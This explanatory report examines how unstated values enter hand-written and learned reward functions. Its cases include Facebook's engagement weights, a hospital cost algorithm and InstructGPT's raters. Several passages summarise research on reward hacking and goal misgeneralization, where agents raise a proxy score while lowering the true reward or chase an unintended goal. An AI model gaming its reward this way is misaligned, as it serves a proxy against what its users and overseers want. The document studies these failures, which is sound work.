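# Implicit values in reward functions: how they get in, who can audit them, and what it costs to change them

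## What does it mean for a reward function to contain values?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to an AI system's action, outcome or answer. Developers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out behaviour and training adjusts it towards whatever earned high numbers. Most tasks involve several things that people care about, such as speed and safety in driving, and a reward function has to combine them into a single number. Doing so sets how much of one thing is worth giving up for how much of another. A designer may have thought hard about this trade-off and written it down, but the system acts on it even if nobody has. These unstated priorities are the implicit values of a reward function.

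In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values, and found that the literature uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They propose that values are general and abstract, goals are what people form out of their values in a particular situation, and preferences are priorities between options. For example, a car maker that values safety might set its cars the goal of keeping a long distance from the vehicle ahead, and so prefer a late arrival to risky overtaking. Someone who inspects only the goal cannot tell whether it came from concern for passengers or a wish to save money on brake pads. McKinlay and colleagues likewise say that auditing goals will not necessarily reveal the values behind them. Reinforcement learning also uses "value" as a technical term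 for the reward a system can expect to collect from some state onwards, but below the word has its ordinary meaning.

### Reward and policy

An objective is the quantity that developers train or tune a system to make as large, or as small, as possible. A reward function is one kind of objective. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the names other fields use for similar quantities, including "cost" in control theory, "fitness" in evolutionary algorithms and "utility" in utility theory. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of the system taking each action in each situation. Each step earns a reward, and the rewards from one run, such as a single drive, add up to a total G. The score of a policy π is the average total over the runs it produces, J(π) = E[G], and training searches for a policy with a high J. A reward function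 therefore ranks policies, and if its ranking differs from the one people would give, a better search will find the wrong policy more reliably.

In chess the ranking is easy to get right. *Reward Learning*, Van Roy's (2025) lecture notes, defines the reward as 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for every other. The reward function doesn't need a separate reward for keeping the queen, because a player protects her only in order to win.

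Outside board games, a computer can seldom measure what people want directly, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A proxy can be nearly right and still rank policies very badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with a three-state environment. One is a common state with reward 0, which the system seldom leaves. To reach a goal state with a large reward M, the system must pass through a middle state with reward −1, and after the goal it returns to the common state. The proxy matches the true reward except in the middle state, where it gives M/20, as if a step towards the goal were good in itself. If M is large and the system stays in the common state for long enough, the policy with the highest proxy score enters the middle state and stays there forever. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest that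 any policy can get.

Even a faultless reward function does not determine what the trained policy will pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. The policy had learned to go right, even though only reaching the coin was rewarded. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

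In a maze experiment by the same group, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward function did not rank colour above shape, so that priority came from elsewhere in the training set-up.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further, denying that reward is a kind of utility function, a statement of how good each outcome is. It describes reward as a force that shapes a network's habits of computation. On this view, inferring a system's goals from its reward would be a mistake, and the maze result supports at least that much. But the reward function still ranks outcomes, and training still pushes the policy towards behaviour that ranks high. The size of the gap between reward and policy depends on the system. A social media feed that sorts posts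 by a score applies the formula each time somebody opens the app, so the formula directly determines the order on the screen. A trained language model no longer uses the reward function, and its behaviour depends on what it learned in training.

### Two posts and a weight

Suppose a platform has to decide which of two posts to show a reader first. For each post it predicts the probability that the reader will like it and the probability that the reader will reply, and computes

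S = w1·P(like) + w2·P(reply).

The weights w1 and w2 each determine how much one measured outcome counts in the score. The example is invented, but Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) report in *Choosing the Right Weights* that recommender systems typically rank by a weighted sum of this kind. Post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. For Post B, the chances are 0.05 and 0.03. With w1 at 1, the scores are as follows.

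| w2 | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | A |
| 7.5 | 0.275 | 0.275 | tie |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |

Post A leads by 0.15 on likes and post B leads by 0.02 on replies, so with w1 fixed at 1, A ranks higher when w2 is below 7.5 (0.15 divided by 0.02) and B ranks higher when it is above. Whoever sets w2 decides how many likes a reply is worth, even if they don't think of it in those terms. Fixing w1 at 1 involves no decision, because only the ratio of the weights affects the order. Multiplying both weights by a hundred makes every score a hundred times larger and leaves the order unchanged. Van Roy notes the general rule that preferences between policies do not depend on the scale of the rewards or on a constant added to all of them.

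An engineer could arrive at w2 = 10 without asking what a reply is worth. According to Milli and colleagues, employees usually choose such weights using surveys, their own judgement and trials of rival versions on different groups of users. A weight also doesn't always express an opinion about worth. In a simplified model with one user and two producers who don't try to game the ranking, Milli and colleagues prove that the best weight for the user is proportional to how well a behaviour indicates that the user values the post, divided by the variance of the prediction. If likes and replies were equally good signs but predictions of replies had twice the variance, the best weight on a reply would be half the weight on a like. So a low w2 may reflect distrust of the predictions rather than a low opinion of replies. The feed makes the same trade-off in either case, and readers can't tell from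 the weight alone why it was chosen.

Knox and colleagues ran a similar test on reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked, a car that arrives safely and a car that crashes halfway, and calculated the crash risk at which setting off earns the same expected score as staying parked. Like w2 = 7.5 in the two-post example, this indifference point shows a trade-off built into the reward function, in this case how much crash risk is acceptable in exchange for a completed trip. Nine published reward functions allowed the calculation. Seven of them scored the crash above staying parked, so the car would set off however high the risk. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, based on a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do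 not apply. It is hard to believe that the other eight reflect what their designers thought about collisions, rather than a consequence of the numbers they chose.

### What the formula leaves out

The two-post score has no term for how the reader feels afterwards, which is equivalent to including one with a weight of zero. If post B starts quarrels that leave people miserable and post A does not, the scores stay the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of how AI systems cause accidents, says that an objective that concentrates on one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". It also warns that a system might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

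Optimising a reward function can still change an outcome that has zero weight in it. Readers' moods may improve as likes increase, or they may worsen because angry posts draw more replies. In the second case, the platform's reward rises with the replies, with no penalty for the worse moods. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case, in which a person cares about several attributes and the reward function covers only some of them. It derives conditions under which optimising such a reward without limit makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The result depends on those conditions and on unlimited optimisation, which no real platform performs.

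A reward function can also give people zero weight. A stakeholder is any party whose interests a system affects. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues count passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and residents along the road, among others. In the two-post example, someone ridiculed in post B may never open the app, in which case they produce no likes or replies and have no influence on the score.

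*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) records a disagreement among researchers: some treat a reward function as a way to specify a task, others as a way to encode broad human values. On the first view, a designer who wants a box moved across a room need not decide what matters in life. The paper's mathematical results favour the second view. If a narrow reward is treated as a proxy for a broad one that includes everything people care about, the pair will always be hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the narrow score while lowering the broad one. This result shows only that such policies exist. Whether training will find a harmful one depends on how capable the system is and what it can reach, so a narrow reward may do little damage in a box-moving robot and a great deal in a feed with many millions of readers.

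### Explicit and implicit values

An explicit value is a priority that someone has stated in a form people can read, and that the developers intend the system to apply. In the earlier example, where w2 = 10, the value is explicit if the platform's policy document reads "we favour conversation over approval, and count one reply as ten likes". If 10 was chosen only because it did best in a trial, it puts the same priority into effect, but the value is implicit. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally models the explicit case. Each agent has one positive weight for each named value, the weights add up to 1, and the agent's reward is the weighted sum. A weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on speed is easy to read as a priority, but a weight on replies is harder to read that way because a reply may express interest, anger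 or a spelling correction.

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) defines a system's values as explicit when its makers have translated them into a structured format, such as a utility function or a set of logical rules, and as implicit when the system relies on patterns in data. Under that definition, values written into a formula are explicit, whereas this report treats them as implicit unless someone has stated the priority.

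People also call values "implicit" for quite different reasons, and it helps to know which one a critic has in mind:

- **Unstated.** Nobody at the platform has ever put the rate of ten likes to a reply into words, and an employee who had to defend it would be working it out for the first time. Questions can cure this. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a proposal for documenting such systems, has designers explain how they decided the scaling of the terms in a reward, and name any parties whose interests they did not intend to take into account.
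- **Unpublished.** A memo inside the company gives the rate and the reasons for it, and outsiders see only the feed. This is really an explicit value that the company keeps to itself, and disclosure is the cure.
- **Spread through model parameters.** Model parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Let the platform replace its formula with a network that reads a post and returns a score, having learned from human ratings. The network might order posts just as w2 = 10 would, yet none of its parameters is the rate. Its own engineers, with every file open in front of them, could not point to the place, and publishing the files would not help a reader find it. Someone has to experiment on the network to learn what it favours.

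These conditions can also occur together. A company may write careful guidelines for its raters and then train a network that departs from them in ways no one has noticed, leaving an unstated priority alongside the stated one.

### Three complaints

Critics of such systems say that their values are opaque, set by one party, and hard to change. The review by McKinlay and colleagues covers all three complaints. It describes goals that do not show the values behind them, and it cites a warning that a small group of developers may determine the values of a powerful AI system, with serious effects on everyone who does not share them. To show that values are hard to change, it draws on a 2017 comparison of people and deep reinforcement learning agents at the video game Frostbite. People could adapt to new goals, but the agents needed complete retraining. This comparison is old and concerns a game,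 so it establishes very little about the systems in use today.

The complaint about control also applies to corporations. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) warns that a reward function aligned only with a corporation's financial interests could lead to exploiting users and vulnerable communities. The paper acknowledges that its method leaves open whose interests should count, and that it makes the "convenient-but-flawed" assumption that many people's preferences simply combine.

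A value can be opaque, controlled by one party, or expensive to change without being the other two. Suppose the platform publishes w2 = 10 with its reasons and keeps the number in a settings file that an engineer can edit in a minute. The value is then transparent and easy to change, but the company alone still decides it. If users, publishers and the company instead jointly choose the ratings that train a small scoring network, which takes an hour to retrain, no single party controls the result and it is easy to change, but nobody can read the rate of exchange off the network. Finally, suppose all the parties agree on the formula and publish it, and the platform then uses it as the reward for training a large model that writes posts. Anyone can read the formula, and it is easy to edit, but after an edit the model will keep writing as it was trained to under the old formula until somebody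 pays for another training run.

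## How do values enter an objective that people write by hand?

Anyone who writes an objective by hand has to choose a target, a proxy for it, and weights for the things measured. They also choose, often without noticing, what to leave out, whose results to average and how far into the future to look. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) complain in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that the design of reward functions has had too little attention, even in self-driving research. Two cases, a hospital algorithm and Facebook's news feed, are well documented because outsiders obtained data that companies normally keep private.

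### The target

The target is what the designers want more of, before they decide how to measure it. Many US hospitals run care-management programmes, which give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so a hospital must decide whether to give them to the patients who would benefit most, the sickest patients, or those who would otherwise cost the most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals use to fill these places. They explain that a hospital wants the patients who will benefit most, but finding them means estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. That assumption favours a very ill person whom extra nursing cannot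 help over a moderately ill one whom it could keep out of hospital.

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product managers' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact more with friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), which draws on internal documents, reported two motives. In public, Zuckerberg cited research that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Inside the company, employees also worried that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Both motives lead to a target of more interaction, but a long quarrel between relatives would increase comments without improving their well-being.

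### The proxy

A hospital has detailed records of what patients cost, but no record of how much care a patient will need next year. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the next year. It was trained to make accurate forecasts, whereas a reinforcement learner is rewarded for its actions. But the choice of what to predict still plays the role of a proxy in a reward function, because hospitals rank patients by the forecast. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th whether to enrol them.

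The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and at any given score the two groups went on to have roughly the same costs. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A forecast of cost will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients, however accurate it is.

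To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a ranking with no such gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, the Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new predictors that differed only in the quantity they predicted, and examined the patients each ranked in the top 3%.

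| Quantity predicted | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share of the patients selected and finds more of the illness, but it misses more of the expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wants to save money could reasonably object to the switch. Obermeyer and colleagues also call the original choice reasonable, since the programme exists partly to cut costs and the whole industry predicted costs. The algorithm could rank sicker Black patients below healthier white ones without anyone holding any view about race.

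Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from each band of scores. Changing the proxy corrected more. After the manufacturer confirmed the result on its own data from 3.7 million patients, it worked with the researchers on a new version that used the same training method but predicted a mixture of health and cost. On the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and the new version reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool called AEquity, which compares candidate quantities on a small sample and may make it possible to catch such a proxy before anyone builds a product on it. Its developers report that 1,024 patients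 were enough to identify the least biased choice in the health-cost case.

### The weights

Facebook had several proxies for its new target, so it had to decide how much weight to give each one, as in the two-post example. It called the combined score "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Frances Haugen, a former employee, later disclosed internal documents that describe how the company set the weights. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz, reports that employees built the first version in just over a month at the end of 2017 and that Facebook launched it early in 2018.

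Facebook gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Metz reports 15 points for accepting an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number for the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger would therefore add 9 points to a post, as much as likes from thirty strangers.

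The company set these numbers partly by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. These methods measure different things, so a comment that a user finds upsetting but feels compelled to answer would do badly in the survey and might do well in the experiments.

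Merrill and Oremus (2021) explain in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article, that Facebook gave its reaction emojis ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") more weight than a like because choosing one took an extra step and suggested a stronger response. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Employees proposed lower weights for some reactions that year, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to apply them worldwide. A staff member later described this as caution about distinguishing between emotions. But equal weights also reflect a judgement about emotions, that an angry reaction is as good a reason to spread a post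 as a love reaction.

| Date | Weight of "angry", with a like at 1 | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "love" and "sad" rose to 2 |

Metz dates the last change to around 1 October 2020, as scheduled in an internal post of 15 September. A planning document from July shows that employees had considered weights of 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction and had asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. After the cut to zero, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The same revision changed other weights and stopped counting single-character comments, so the cut may not account for all of the improvement.

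Facebook disputed the wider story. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. She also said Facebook had tested three versions on some users before the launch. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, told Merrill and Oremus that Facebook was working to reduce the spread of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. A third, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

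Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the Washington Post's headline singled out anger when all five new reactions had the same weight, so readers could easily conclude that Facebook had chosen to promote rage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", which gave it far more influence over the feed. The criticism is fair about motive, since Facebook gave anger no special treatment. But a feed ranks individual posts, so a false story that attracted mostly angry reactions still gained 5 points from each of them, however often people used "love" on other posts. Techdirt also writes that Facebook cut only the angry reaction in 2018, whereas Merrill and Oremus report the same cut for all five, and Metz reports that the weights were still equal in December 2019.

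Weights can also reflect a business plan. Merrill and Oremus found that Facebook tended to set high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt, and that the weight on live video could reach 600. They also describe how Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful. This was enough to bury an average post, which had a few hundred points, but some posts scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after the penalty. Because scores had no upper limit, the penalty effectively exempted the most popular harmful posts, though nobody had decided that it should.

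A company that has adopted a score may also use it to judge proposed corrections. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that were likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Hagey and Horwitz quote her account of the response from Zuckerberg, who was open to testing the change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to measure healthier interaction, but employees were now telling him that it rewarded unhealthy interaction. Under his condition, the company would reject a fix that worked by removing high-scoring quarrels, because removing them would lower MSI.

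### What is left out

Every hand-written objective leaves something out, and designers need to know when this is safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proposes a strict test. Take a true reward function and a proxy, and let J1(π) and J2(π) be the average totals that a policy π earns under each of them. The pair is hackable if the system could follow two policies, π and π′, such that

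J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. The pair is unhackable if no switch between policies does this.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 only for the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner values the second plan twice as much. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's values form an unhackable pair. Any change that raises the proxy adds at least one clean room and leaves at most the kitchen uncleaned in exchange, so the owner is never worse off.

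Crude weights can cause the same trouble as omissions. Suppose the owner values cleaning the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each. The robot will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the owner values the first option at 2.5 and the second at 3. If the owner valued the kitchen at 2, the owner would also prefer the attic and bedroom, and the equal weights would do no harm.

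So far the robot has either always cleaned a room or never cleaned it. With a stochastic policy, it can clean a room on some days chosen at random, and then even the proxy that omitted only the kitchen can fail. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on a random nine days out of ten. The proxy score averages 0.9 a day, and the owner's score averages 1.9. If the robot then starts cleaning the attic every day and stops cleaning the kitchen, the proxy score rises to 1 and the owner's score falls to 1.

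The paper's main theorem shows that such failures are unavoidable when the system can follow any stochastic policy. The proxy and the true reward are then an unhackable pair only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's score is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Stochastic policies allow small adjustments to these frequencies in every possible direction. Unless the two reward functions rank all such adjustments the same way, at least one adjustment will raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score near the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

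The theorem does not apply to some narrower sets of policies. For any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, the paper proves that every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. In the finite environments the paper considers, this result covers the set of all policies that never act at random. The proof shows that such a proxy exists, but a designer still has to find it, and the kitchen example shows how easily a small change in what the owner wants can make a proxy hackable.

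A hackable pair need not lead to harm, because training may never find the bad policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* therefore says its definition may be too strict, and calls for measures that account for which policies training is likely to reach. It cites experiments by Pan and colleagues as evidence that training does sometimes reach the bad ones. They built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five.

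### Whose results go into the average

Objectives usually score a system by its average result, so designers have to decide whom to average over. Suppose a change to a feed makes 90% of users better off by 1 point each and the other 10% worse off by 5. The average rises by 0.4, so a company that goes by the average will adopt the change, while one that requires every group to come out ahead will reject it. Averaging over visits instead of people could also change the decision, because someone who opens the app twenty times a day would count twenty times.

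Facebook surveyed people in five of its largest countries and then applied the MSI score worldwide. Metz reports that people in Myanmar took "haha" as an insult on a post that was not meant to be funny, yet in December 2019 it had the same weight there as "love". In April 2018, the company found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September 2018, it had identified 11 countries where it would combine MSI with more video. An average over all users can hide losses like these as long as gains elsewhere are larger.

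The hospital algorithm would also have passed a test based on averages. It predicted cost well, both overall and for each race. The gap appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health by race.

### The time horizon

Many decisions have effects that arrive at different times, and an objective has to say how much the later ones count. In reinforcement learning, the usual method is to multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a number from 0 to 1 called the discount factor. The total for a run becomes

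G = r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + …

With one step per year and a discount factor γ of 0.95, a benefit of 100 ten years away counts as 100 × 0.95^10, or about 60. With γ at 0.90, it counts as about 35. If the system can have 50 now instead, it will wait for the larger benefit in the first case and take the 50 in the second. The choice changes at a γ of about 0.933, where 100 in ten years is worth 50 today. If the benefit is twenty years away, it counts as about 36 with γ at 0.95 and about 12 with γ at 0.90, so the ratio between the two values grows from about 1.7 at ten years to about 3 at twenty.

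Designers often discount for technical reasons. With γ below 1, the total reward stays finite even if a run never ends, and a lower γ can reflect doubt about whether later rewards will arrive at all. Designers can discount for these reasons without believing that people in ten years' time matter less than people today, but the system will make the same choices as if they did believe it. If the burdens of a decision fall on later users or on children, γ also sets how much those people count relative to everyone else.

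The length of a step affects the time horizon as much as the discount factor does. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. That is about seven seconds for a car that makes ten decisions a second, and about ten weeks for a system that makes one decision a day. A designer who copies 0.99 from one project to another may therefore greatly change the time horizon.

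An objective can also ignore the future without using a discount factor. The hospital algorithm predicts costs for one year, so a disease that will become serious in the third year has no direct effect on the score, even if treating it now would help most. A Facebook researcher argued in a November 2018 memo that rewarding posts for the clicks that negative comments brought in was like feeding users fast food, whose short-term value did not justify the long-term harm. A score that counts this week's comments does not account for users who leave next year because of them.

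## How do values enter a reward learned from human judgements?

Facebook's score gave a five-word insult the same points as a kind comment of the same length. Anyone who reads the two comments can see the difference. The main argument for learning a reward from human judgements is that people can recognise a good answer even if they couldn't write a formula for one. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can still choose between them.

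Rewards for some physical movements, such as backflips, are also difficult to design by hand, so *Preference Transformer* (2023) learned one from 300 queries to people and used it to train a simulated robot to do double backflips. People can't judge everything a system does in training, which may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) therefore had people compare a small sample of behaviour, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained the system on that function.

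A learned reward avoids the crude proxies of a hand-written formula, but it still contains trade-offs. These trade-offs come from the raters, the instructions and examples a company gives them, and the language model the company starts with.

### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training a language model on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows requests. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Its models then wrote four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs of answers per prompt.

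OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer. To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y1 to y2 is

P(y1 over y2) = exp(r(x,y1)) / [exp(r(x,y1)) + exp(r(x,y2))].

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the formula gives the raters' actual choices as high a probability as possible.

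Suppose raters compare two answers to a factual question, one direct and one hedged, and choose the hedged answer 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so its score should be higher by log 3, or about 1.1. This difference sets how much the reward favours caution over plain speaking, although each rater only chose between two texts. The formula gives the same scores whether all raters lean slightly towards caution or a firm majority favours it and a firm minority doesn't. It also treats each choice as independent, but Lambert points out that people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row.

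### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage, OpenAI trained the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A policy that pursued the score alone could drift into kinds of text that the reward model had never learned to judge. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the policy as it was before this stage. Training maximises

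E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. In the example, suppose the reference model gives the hedged answer 20% of the time and the direct answer 80% of the time. The raters still prefer the hedged answer by 3 to 1.

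| β | Hedged answers from the best policy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% |

With β at 1, multiplying the reference model's odds of 1 to 4 by the raters' odds of 3 to 1 gives the policy odds of 3 to 4. With β at 0.1, the policy almost always follows the raters' majority preference, even though a quarter of their choices went against it. An engineer may choose β only to keep the text fluent, but that choice also sets how much the raters' preferences count relative to the reference model's habits. Real training only approximates this ideal policy, so these figures are a guide to the direction of the effect.

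The method worked well for OpenAI, which used it to train InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

### Training without a reward model

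Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train on the same pairs without building a reward model at all. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The last term takes a lot of computation to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. This leaves only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each answer, so developers can adjust the policy directly until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a bigger adjustment when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

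The reward still exists, but anyone who wants it has to compute it from the policy. With β at 1, training raised the probability of the hedged answer in the example from 20% to 43% and lowered that of the direct one from 80% to 57%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.76 and −0.34, and their difference is the same 1.1 that a reward model would have learned. The calculation requires the reference model as well as the finished policy, because a 43% share of hedged answers could be a rise or a fall. Without the prompt term, it also can't compare the rewards of answers to different prompts.

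Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any preferences that a separate reward model could represent with the Bradley-Terry formula. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO keeps the drift penalty implicitly, through its use of the reference model. Dropping the reward model therefore removes one object that people could inspect, but the raters' choices and the starting model still shape the result.

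### Raters, instructions and examples

Ouyang and colleagues give an unusually full account of whose judgements went into InstructGPT, though it covers one company's practice in 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen answered an anonymous survey, and three quarters of those respondents were under 35. Their most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

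OpenAI selected the contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers about which answers were better and which texts were sensitive, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Someone whose judgements differed greatly from the researchers' was therefore less likely to be hired. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had just one person judge most comparisons.

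To find out how much the choice of individual raters mattered, the researchers divided them into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four groups and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters they had not learned from, and 72.4% of those made by raters they had. Swapping one rater for another would apparently have changed little. But all the raters were hired through the same process, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with raters recruited differently.

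Values also enter through the instructions that raters receive. When OpenAI collected training data for InstructGPT, it told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. These values were explicit, since the raters could read them, but a network trained on the raters' choices may not apply them as intended. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They did not test this by changing the instruction and retraining the model.

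A company also chooses the prompts that raters see. About 27,000 of the 33,000 ranked prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and contractors wrote the rest. About 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' contacts. Customers' aims may also differ from those of the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. Raters couldn't see where an answer would appear, so they couldn't correct for this.

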